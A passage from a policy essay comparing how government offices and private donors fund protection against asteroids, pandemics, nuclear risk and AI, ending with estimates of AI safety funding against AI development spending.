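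But these companies want contracts, and more contracts may not be the best way to prepare for a pandemic. A company that makes an anthrax drug benefits when the government buys more of it, even if spending the same money on helping poor countries detect outbreaks would save more lives. In 2026 Congress raised BARDA's own budget slightly but not the state grants. Lobbying by suppliers could explain the difference, but so could a belief that new drugs and vaccines were more useful.

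Suppliers couldn't stop the health department from winding down 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects in 2025. BARDA's funding may be steady but still too low, since it is far below what the government's own experts say the agency needs.

### AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, without passing a law to establish it. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons.

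The American institute has changed more. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By November 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

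The center also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been filling in. The center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

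If the institutes share what they learn, safety testing is roughly a better-shot good, and Hirshleifer's theory predicts that the country with the most at stake will pay the most. That should be the United States, whose economy is about eight times the size of Britain's and includes most of the leading AI companies. Yet Britain spends eight times as much on its institute as the United States does. Other American agencies may do some of the same testing, but the priorities of each government's leaders probably explain more of the gap.

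The American center has influential supporters. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that it could use more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give it more money. In June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the center into law and authorize funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. In November he and his allies hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress began on January 3, 2027. The legislation would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Even with an authorization, the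 center would still have to wait for an appropriation, as the asteroid survey did after 2005.

The White House's 2027 budget request includes a smaller increase for the center, from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST. The White House's stated reasons are faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. The center could therefore more than double its budget without doing any more safety testing. Asteroid observations also got more money for a reason other than safety, when NASA was looking for places to send astronauts, but the telescopes still found dangerous asteroids. If the center spends its new money promoting American AI, it might do nothing about dangerous systems.

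### Which offices lasted

| Office | Legal basis | Money and staff | Outside supporters | After changes of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary Defense Coordination Office | NASA's decision, to carry out a duty set by law | Own budget line, $296.7 million in 2024; one full-time employee in 2025 | Space enthusiasts and spacecraft builders | Survived three |
| NSC health offices, 1998 to 2018 | President's decision | Part of the NSC staff | Mainly health security experts | Closed under three successive presidents |
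| Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy | 2022 law | No sum in the section creating it; about 20 staff at its peak, one official in July 2026 | Mainly health security experts | Empty within six months |
| BARDA | 2006 law | Own budget line, $1,050 million in 2026 | Drug and vaccine companies | Survived four |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | About $80 million a year | AI researchers | Survived one, then changed its name |
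| US AI center | Commerce Department's decision | About $10 million a year | OpenAI and some members of Congress | Survived one, with a new name and purpose |

A founding law seems to have protected these offices less than one might expect. The planetary defense office had none and survived three changes of president, while the pandemic office had one and was empty within six months. An office may be more likely to survive if it funds outsiders. When a president closes an office that only gives advice, a couple of dozen officials lose their jobs, and most of them can find other work in government. Closing BARDA would cost companies across the country hundreds of millions of dollars.

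BARDA is also the only one of the six that clearly had a duty, a large budget and people with a reason to defend it. The planetary defense office had a duty and a budget but little standing within NASA. The pandemic office had high formal standing but hardly any money. The comparison gives the original claim some support, though it suggests that an office's standing may come from its suppliers as much as from its rank.

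Six cases can't settle the matter, especially when they differ in so many ways. Congress may fund BARDA generously because it values vaccines, in which case the suppliers are a result of the funding rather than its cause. Timing is also a problem, because governments tend to found offices when interest in a hazard is already high. Suppose an epidemic leads Congress to create an office and double the preparedness budget from $1 billion to $2 billion. A comparison of the years before and after would make the office appear responsible for the extra $1 billion, even if Congress would have spent it anyway.

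Closures could be a better test, particularly if the reason had nothing to do with the hazard. The 2018 merger may qualify, if Morrison is right that its purpose was to shrink the NSC. But the White House offices never controlled much money, so closing them reveals little about the effect of having a budget line. Closing an agency like BARDA in a quiet year would be more informative, but no president has done that.

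### Can a weak office make things worse?

An office with too little money or authority could do harm if it leads others to assume the problem is being handled. There are hints of this at NASA. Its asteroid strategy gave tasks to offices across the agency, but the NASA Office of Inspector General found that some of them didn't know about their tasks or who was responsible for them. Biodefense, which lacked a strong central office, had a similar problem. Randall Larsen, a national security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, found that in 2015 some 60 Senate-confirmed officials had duties related to biodefense or outbreaks, but none of them had it as a full-time job.

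A weak office makes things worse only if someone else would have done more without it. That doesn't seem to have been true of asteroids. NASA had no planetary defense office between 2006 and 2010, and nobody else paid for the survey that Congress had ordered.

A weak office can also make neglect easier to prove. Because the asteroid program existed, auditors could examine it and report in 2014, and again in 2025, that one full-time employee was running it. A law required the White House to have a pandemic office, so journalists could report that it was empty. The American AI center is more worrying because, since it stopped publishing its safety reports, people outside the government have had little way to judge its work but may still assume that it is checking the systems they use.

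## Case histories of private donors who stepped in

Some foundations and wealthy people pay for prevention that governments and markets don't fund. Such a donor is called a funder of last resort. Olson set altruists like these aside when he explained why large groups fail to organize. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, runs a fund that might step in when a major funder stops funding an important field.

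Private donors don't have to win re-election, and those who care about foreigners or future generations can give their interests full weight. But most donors have far less money than a government. They can pay for an entire public good, for a demonstration project that a government may then take over, or for advocacy, which here includes policy research.

Suppose a warning system costs $500 million and a donor has $10 million. The donor's money could buy 2 percent of the system, which is useless on its own. If the donor instead pays for a trial or a campaign that makes a government 5 percentage points more likely to build the system, the gift brings in $25 million of public money on average. If the chance rises by only 1 point, the gift brings in $5 million, less than the donor spent. Donors rarely know which estimate is closer to the truth.

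### Donations for an asteroid telescope

The B612 Foundation, a California nonprofit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, tried to fund an entire asteroid search with private donations. In 2012 it announced Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope meant to reach the 140-meter goal that Congress had set for NASA. According to SpaceNews, the foundation compared its fundraising to that for a museum or a university building.

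Sentinel needed $30 million to $40 million a year. The foundation raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. It spent more than $1.5 million of the 2013 money on expenses. Even with no expenses, the foundation would have needed about 280 years to pay for the telescope at the 2013 rate.

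People who give to a museum can see their names on the wall and meet other donors at the opening, the kind of separate rewards that Olson thought large groups needed. A telescope orbiting the Sun offers much less of these rewards, which may help explain the failure.

NASA agreed in May 2012 to help the B612 Foundation with communications and data analysis, but by July 2014 the foundation had met none of the agreed milestones. NASA ended the agreement in August 2015, after spending about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time on it. The foundation replied in its *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act* that Sentinel's schedule had always depended on fundraising.

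By 2017 Lu was planning a much smaller project of five to ten satellites, each with a 15-centimeter telescope, to look for smaller asteroids. They would use "synthetic tracking", in which fast computers correct for an asteroid's motion so that a small telescope can detect it. SpaceNews reported that his team had tested the method on the ground and hoped to fly a demonstration satellite. *B612 Studying Smallsat Missions to Search for Near Earth Objects* adds that the foundation had become more confident that other telescopes would find the larger asteroids. The foundation was in effect now paying for a demonstration instead of the whole public good.

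### Vaccines without a market

Some vaccines are worth developing but would lose money for any company that made them. Suppose a vaccine costs $200 million to develop, and there is a one in five chance of an epidemic in which governments would buy $500 million worth of doses. A company would average only $100 million in sales, so it doesn't develop the vaccine. If the vaccine would prevent $5 billion of harm in such an epidemic, it is worth an average of $1 billion to society.

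The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) set out to develop vaccines before outbreaks, so that health workers could use them quickly once one began. Some of its founders came up with the idea at the World Economic Forum's 2016 meeting in Davos, after the slow international response to Ebola. CEPI (2017) announced its launch a year later with $460 million from the governments of Germany, Japan and Norway, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

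CEPI's early targets were Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS, a respiratory disease. In CIDRAP News' *New $460 million effort takes aim at MERS, Lassa, Nipah*, Michael Osterholm, who had helped choose the targets, described CEPI's work as a "proof-of-concept approach". Governments helped pay for it from the start.

The European Commission also planned to contribute €250 million, according to GloPID-R, a network of research funders. Devex's *CEPI a year in* reported that commitments from Belgium, Australia and Canada had brought CEPI's budget to $625 million by early 2018, out of a goal of $1 billion. That was less than the $700 million in promises that the World Economic Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017) mentioned at the launch, so some of those promises may not have been firm.

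### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had supported work to reduce nuclear risks since the 1980s, mostly by paying for research, meetings between experts from rival countries, and advocacy. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon credits researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution with the plan for securing loose nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York were the main supporters of such work. Congress then paid for a program to secure the weapons. Krepon was a longtime arms control advocate and not a neutral judge, but the case shows that donors who fund policy research can hope for the government to pay for carrying out the resulting plans.

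In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation adopted a more ambitious strategy, which it called a Big Bet. It hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025, and by 2030 an international agreement on the materials needed to make nuclear weapons. Between 2014 and 2020 it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million. According to the foundation, its outside evaluators found that grantees had produced many credible proposals and contributed to some policy changes in individual countries. But the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed, the treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015, and the evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to the strategy's larger goals.

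In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the MacArthur Foundation cited an evaluation of its nuclear strategy as its reason for leaving the nuclear field. The evaluation is weak support for such a broad decision. It covered only one strategy, and MacArthur itself warned readers not to treat it as a judgment on the whole field. It also compared 2020 with 2015, when it should have compared 2020 with what that year would have been like without the grants. MacArthur could have chosen another nuclear strategy instead of leaving. Its new president and the departure of its senior nuclear program officer may have mattered as much as the evaluation.

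Estimates of the loss depend on how one counts the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, cited two estimates of MacArthur's share. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) used MacArthur's average giving from 2014 to 2020.

| Estimate | Private funding per year | MacArthur's share | Left without MacArthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | 54% | $24 million |
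| ORS Impact, MacArthur's evaluators | $81 million | 45% | $45 million |
| Toma | $47 million | 32% | $32 million |

MacArthur's exit may have cut the field's private funding by about a third. That is as plausible as the commonly cited half, because a foundation can look unusually large in a year when it makes several multiyear grants.

MacArthur spent a final sum of about $30 million over roughly three years, including $12.8 million for ten organizations that the rest of the field relied on. Nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money by the end, but most were worried about keeping up their work, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). A few grantees also saw that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. John Tierney, who led the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,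 told supporters that the center would lose a $335,000-a-year grant.

Other donors have replaced part of MacArthur's funding. In April 2025 Carnegie, by then the largest private funder of nuclear work, organized a consortium with up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025)). Even if the consortium spent all of that in one year, it would spend less than MacArthur's average of $15 million a year.

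Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications and that it funded twelve projects for $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for promising proposals at more than $68 million, about twelve times what the consortium awarded. Longview belongs to the consortium and is trying to attract donors, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap. Promising proposals may also turn out badly, but the field doesn't seem short of projects.

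### The Future Fund's unpaid grants

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with interests including biosecurity and AI safety. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, a page on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. By November it had granted about $100 million, roughly twice what all private donors gave to nuclear issues in a year.

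FTX collapsed that month, and the fund's whole team resigned. In an open letter, they wrote that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

A donor who promises money and then fails to pay it can do more harm than one who refuses. Suppose a donor promises a biosecurity group $600,000 over two years, and the group hires three researchers for that time. If the donor collapses after paying $150,000, the group must find the other $450,000 or dismiss people who may have turned down other jobs to join it. If the donor had refused at the start, the group could have looked for money elsewhere before hiring anyone.

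The collapse also reduced the funding expected for nuclear security. Toma had expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview planned to give around $10 million, which the Future Fund was supposed to provide. Without that money, Longview's nuclear program had only about $500,000 to give in 2023, which left the expected gap at nearly $15 million unless other donors came forward.

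### Fields that depend on one or two donors

A large donor can make a small field fragile even while it is still giving, because other donors may free ride on it, as countries do in Varian's model. If Carnegie and several smaller foundations all want to reduce the risk of nuclear war, each has less reason to fund that work while MacArthur is funding it.

The model also predicts that other donors will give more when the largest one leaves. Some did, but not enough to make up the loss, perhaps because they cared less about the subject or because new donors take time to find. Grantees of several programs that MacArthur closed told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that nuclear security had the most trouble because so few others funded it.

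MacArthur stopped funding this work because its priorities changed, and the Future Fund stopped because it lost its source of money. Neither stopped because the danger had fallen. The Future Fund's grantees had no warning. MacArthur's had about three years to prepare, but its staff still concluded that a foundation should plan its exit from the beginning and tell grantees clearly what to expect.

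### What private budgets can buy

Advocacy and pilot projects suit private budgets better than spacecraft or stockpiles do. Carnegie has spent a little over $160 million on more than 600 nuclear security grants since 1983, just over a third of Sentinel's price. A donor can also stop after one disappointing research grant, whereas a telescope can't find any asteroids until it is finished.

Stockpiles are even harder for private donors to fund. The full $1 billion that the Future Fund once considered giving away could have covered the American stockpile for about a year.

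The price alone doesn't explain Sentinel's failure, because CEPI began with slightly more money than Sentinel would have cost. Three governments and two very rich foundations backed CEPI, and it could start work on one vaccine before it had the money for the next.

Advocacy is much harder to evaluate than a telescope, whose asteroid discoveries astronomers can count. Nobody can tell whether a meeting between American and Russian experts prevented a nuclear war, so a board that wants visible results may abandon good work or continue bad work for years.

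### Does private money replace public money?

A gift adds nothing if it only replaces money a government would have spent anyway, which economists call crowding out. For example, country A, one of three that share a river, would build three reservoirs on its own, at a cost of 10 each. If a donor builds one, A still wants three in total, so it builds two. A saves 10 and nobody gets extra protection.

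Suppose A thinks the design has only a one in ten chance of working. The first reservoir would save A 45 if it worked, so it is worth only 4.5 on average, and A builds none. If a donor builds one and it works, A will build two more. The same gift can therefore either replace public money or attract it, depending on what the government would have done otherwise.

Sentinel is the case that most clearly suggests crowding out. When Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroids in 2013, he said the B612 Foundation was "doing what we need to do." Mark Sykes worked on NEOCam, the proposed NASA telescope that later became NEO Surveyor. In Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, he said the promise of a free telescope had kept NASA from making a critical investment.

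Sykes had an interest in NEOCam, and the dates support only a modest version of his claim. Scientists first proposed NEOCam in 2006, six years before the B612 Foundation announced Sentinel, and NASA still hadn't built it by then. NASA chose NEOCam as one of five missions for further study a month after ending its agreement with the foundation, but the delays continued. Sentinel can account for at most about three years of the delay. It may have done some harm in those years by letting officials cite it when Congress asked what they were doing.

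CEPI is better evidence that private money can lead governments to contribute, since other countries joined after the first donors committed. But three governments were among those first donors, and they might have acted without the foundations. The countries that joined later may also have taken their contributions from other health programs.

MacArthur's exit is a rough test of whether private grants had been holding back public spending. If they had, governments should have spent more once the grants ended. Instead, the US government was laying off staff and planning to cut its arms control work in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*. Those cuts were part of a much wider effort to shrink the government, so they don't rule out that the grants had held back public spending slightly.

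Some work carries little risk of crowding out because governments don't want to fund it. Toma put private spending on nuclear issues at about $42 million a year after MacArthur's exit and US government spending at $63.4 billion, roughly 1,500 times as much. But much of the private money pays for independent criticism of what governments do with their weapons, which a defence ministry is unlikely to fund.

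### Who sets the priorities

Private donors decide which funding gaps to fill and which to leave open. Five people ran the Future Fund, which considered giving away up to $1 billion in a year, and voters had no say in how they spent the money. American taxpayers also pay part of the cost of many gifts, because donors can deduct them from taxable income. When one foundation supplies a third or a half of a field's money, researchers have good reason to study whatever interests that foundation. Toma adds that some funders give a favourite organization enough to survive for years but not enough to do its work well.

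The usual reply is that without these donors there would often have been no funding. This is fairly convincing for nuclear policy research, where other donors replaced only part of MacArthur's money and public spending did not fill the gap. It is less convincing for Sentinel, because NASA already had a proposal for a similar telescope. The reply also leaves open how a donor should choose among the many projects that nobody else will fund. In the nuclear consortium, the donors still make the choices, but the consortium publishes data on who applied and how reviewers selected the winners, which makes those choices easier to criticize.

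## Counting the money: AI safety research and AI development

Private donors gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are the sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, appears in its own list. The totals include money for policy work, training programs and advocacy as well as research.

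| Funder | 2025, in millions | 2026, expected | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 | $1,000 | The funder's announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | $200 | A hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 | $100 | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 | A job advertisement |
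| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | $64 | Published grant recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 | The fund's own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 | $40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 | $20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 | $33 | Various |

Some money appears twice because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a smaller funder that makes its own grants. Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare.

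### Checking the largest entries

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away money that comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund got its 2025 figure of $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure, from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. That description doesn't mention policy grants, which could explain part of the difference. But the public lists leave out some large grants, so even $409 million may be too low.

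Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to the same categories in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024. But a commitment can pay for several years of work. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. If both spend the money evenly, only about $58 million of that $138 million will pay for the first year's work, so AI safety groups will probably spend much less in 2026 than donors promise them that year.

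The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the hardest large donor to count. It gave about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the program. The program covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of these grants, so Manifund's figure of $250 million is mostly a guess.

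Longview's figure includes money that others donate on its recommendation. Longview itself reports only a few parts of the figure, including a fund that paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects in February 2025. It invited three more rounds of proposals in 2026 but had named no recipients by November.

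The 2025 total is therefore a reasonable estimate of what donors gave to AI safety, broadly defined. The 2026 total is partly a forecast and could easily be wrong by several hundred million dollars.

### A field with one very large donor

Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of Manifund's 2025 total and will probably supply about 54 percent in 2026. If it left, AI safety would suffer more than nuclear security did when MacArthur left, because MacArthur had provided between a third and a half of nuclear security's private funding.

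The smaller donors aren't all independent of Moskovitz either. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had previously been the fund's only donor, is paying the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organization more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, to over $200 million. That was about a fifth of its giving to all causes.

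Money from the OpenAI Foundation would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on the value of an AI company. Observer put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion in March 2026. If OpenAI's value collapsed, the foundation's grantees could face the same trouble as the Future Fund's. Coefficient has tried to avoid this kind of financial interest. When it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity.

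### Governments and companies

Governments appear to spend much less than private donors. The British and American AI institutes have about $90 million a year between them. Other public programs, including ones in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, add roughly $150 million over several years. If that money is spread over four years, governments spend a little under $130 million a year in total, not counting secret programs.

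Companies also fund outside researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute set up. Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, so a careless count could include the same money under governments, companies and donors. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing time it valued at $250 million over five years. Nvidia's real cost is probably lower, since it makes the chips.

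The companies' spending on their own safety work is the biggest unknown. Zaremba wrote that AI companies were "investing substantial resources in model safety", but he gave no figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose much more about its finances when it prepared to go public in 2026. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company treats computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how much goes to each of training, research and customers.

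Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. At that rate, each 1 percent spent on safety would come to about $119 million a year, roughly twice what Longview directed to AI safety in 2025. At 5 percent, Anthropic would be spending about $593 million a year on computing for safety, more than all the donors in Manifund's list gave in 2025. Any estimate of total safety spending therefore depends heavily on the share of computing that companies use for safety, which they don't publish.

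### What counts as safety research?

Even a company that published its spending would have to decide what to count as safety research. Engineers often train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This can teach a model to refuse to help build a weapon, but it also makes the model better at following a customer's instructions. A search of online research papers found 25 on this method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting them all as safety research would imply that the field grew about seventyfold in four years, but much of that growth was ordinary product development.

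The OpenAI Foundation's idea of model safety includes making models truthful and reliable, which paying customers also want. Similarly, security that prevents thieves from copying a dangerous model protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. Epoch AI raises a different problem, because its data can inform AI policy without making any AI system safer. A count of policy work might include its $68 million grant, but a count of technical research would not.

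Suppose a company spends $100 million on training its models to behave well, and would have spent $90 million of that just to please its customers. All $100 million may make the models safer, but only $10 million is prevention that the company wouldn't have funded for commercial reasons. A government measuring total protection should count the full $100 million, while a donor looking for neglected work needs to know which parts companies won't fund. Nobody has published a count for a major AI company that separates the safety spending it would have made for commercial reasons from the rest.

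### What companies spend on development

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centers and their equipment. This is a poor measure of AI capabilities spending (spending to make AI systems more capable) because most of those data centers serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They used part of that to answer customers' questions.

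The cost of research and training is a better measure. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI hadn't published accounts, so the 2024 estimates relied on press reports that Epoch AI collected.

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes its finances to investors, provides a check on this method. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives the prospectus figure for computing and infrastructure as $7.33 billion, so the estimate was about 7 percent too low. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's total expenses was less accurate, at $9.7 billion compared with $12.65 billion of operating expenses in the prospectus.

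Headline figures for the cost of training an AI model greatly understate the cost of developing it, because companies run many experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose accounts became public through their stock listings.

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent roughly $13 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. That figure leaves out salaries and every other developer, including Google and the Chinese companies, so the worldwide total must be considerably higher. The $13 billion includes whatever computing the two companies used for safety research.

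### Ratios from 10 to 1 to 14,500 to 1

| Development spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing in 2025, less 5 percent assumed to go to safety: $12.4 billion | Donations in 2025 plus that 5 percent: $1.2 billion | 10 to 1 |
| The same research computing, with nothing taken off: $13.1 billion | Donations in 2025: $566 million | 23 to 1 |
| Capital spending that four companies planned for 2026: $725 billion | Donations expected in 2026: $1.85 billion | 390 to 1 |
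| The same capital spending: $725 billion | High estimate for 2020: $50 million | 14,500 to 1 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the largest ratio is about 1,400 times the smallest. The 5 percent is only an assumption, chosen to show how much company safety work could matter.

The last row uses an old estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put that year's spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. This was a reasonable figure to quote in 2020, but comparing it with 2026 spending on data centers makes the gap look far larger than it is.

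People who argue for more safety research often quote a round ratio such as 1,000 to 1 without naming the two figures behind it, so readers can't trace where it came from. Dividing the capital plans for 2026 by donations in 2025 gives a similar ratio, about 1,280 to 1, but this compares different years, counts data centers that mostly serve customers, and leaves out all the safety work inside companies.

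The 23 to 1 ratio is more useful, though it understates the gap by omitting most developers and overstates it by omitting companies' own safety research. Developers probably spend at least ten times as much on AI capabilities as donors spend on safety, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

### Counting papers and people

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 percent of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. This is a share of papers, not of money or researchers. It counts a short paper and a major discovery equally, and it leaves out research that companies keep secret, which includes some of their most important work. The period also ended just as ChatGPT was drawing far more attention to AI.

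Research on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, has grown quickly since then. A similar keyword search found about 34 papers from 2020 and 657 from 2025. Other AI research also grew, so this doesn't show that safety's share rose.

Staff numbers would be a better measure of effort than papers, but staff are even harder to count. A few thousand people worldwide work on AI risk, including in policy and administration. Companies seldom publish how many of their researchers work on safety, and an engineer who trains a model to be both helpful and harmless could be counted as a safety researcher or as another kind of AI researcher. Such records therefore can't provide a reliable ratio of the two.

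### Does the share matter?

Safety donations can grow quickly and still fall as a share of all AI spending. They more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, according to Manifund's figures. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic was growing unusually fast, so other companies' spending may not have outgrown donations by as much.

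Whether a fall in safety's share of AI spending is bad depends on the kind of safety work. Suppose researchers need $500 million to find a way to keep AI systems honest, and the method then works on every system. This is close to the better-shot good described earlier. Researchers need the same $500 million whether companies spend $10 billion or $100 billion on development, so donors should care about total safety funding. But suppose every new system needs $50 million of independent testing. If the number of new systems rises from ten a year to forty, annual testing costs rise from $500 million to $2 billion, and safety funding has to keep pace with development.

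If companies spend more to build dangerous systems sooner, safety researchers have less time to find a method that works on all of them, and a larger safety budget may not make up for the lost years.

### Could the field use more money?

Some people who want more AI safety research doubt that extra donations would produce much of it, because a field can use only so much money well. This limit is called its absorptive capacity. Suppose 500 people can each lead one safety project, and each project costs $2 million a year. The field can then use $1 billion a year. If donors give $2 billion a year before anyone trains more leaders, they may mostly pay the same 500 people higher salaries or fund weaker projects.

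Coefficient Giving provides some support for this view. It says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Other funders are also short of staff. Manifund's figures work out to about 140 full-time employees, including some operations staff, for the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or about $13 million each. The OpenAI Foundation had publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team.

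Much more money may be coming. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year on all causes. If donors gave AI safety 5 percent of the lower figure, that would match the 2026 total. But some of the assets will be hard to sell, and their owners may prefer other causes.

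The usual reply is that money can increase a field's capacity, though this takes time. Coefficient encourages groups to offer salaries that compete with those at AI companies and to buy more computing power, which can absorb large sums without many new employees. It committed $160 million to Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and is offering founders of other new groups from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It also argues that a dollar now is worth more to groups than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Health departments face the same problem when they have to recruit during an outbreak.

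Small projects still run out of money. In 2026 a new program called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it gave $1 million to 33 projects. If all 33 were among those endorsed, another 58 endorsed projects went unfunded, and supporting them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million. Coefficient also expects to keep turning down proposals it considers good. The shortage of people who can judge projects may explain why some researchers lack funding while donors have large budgets.

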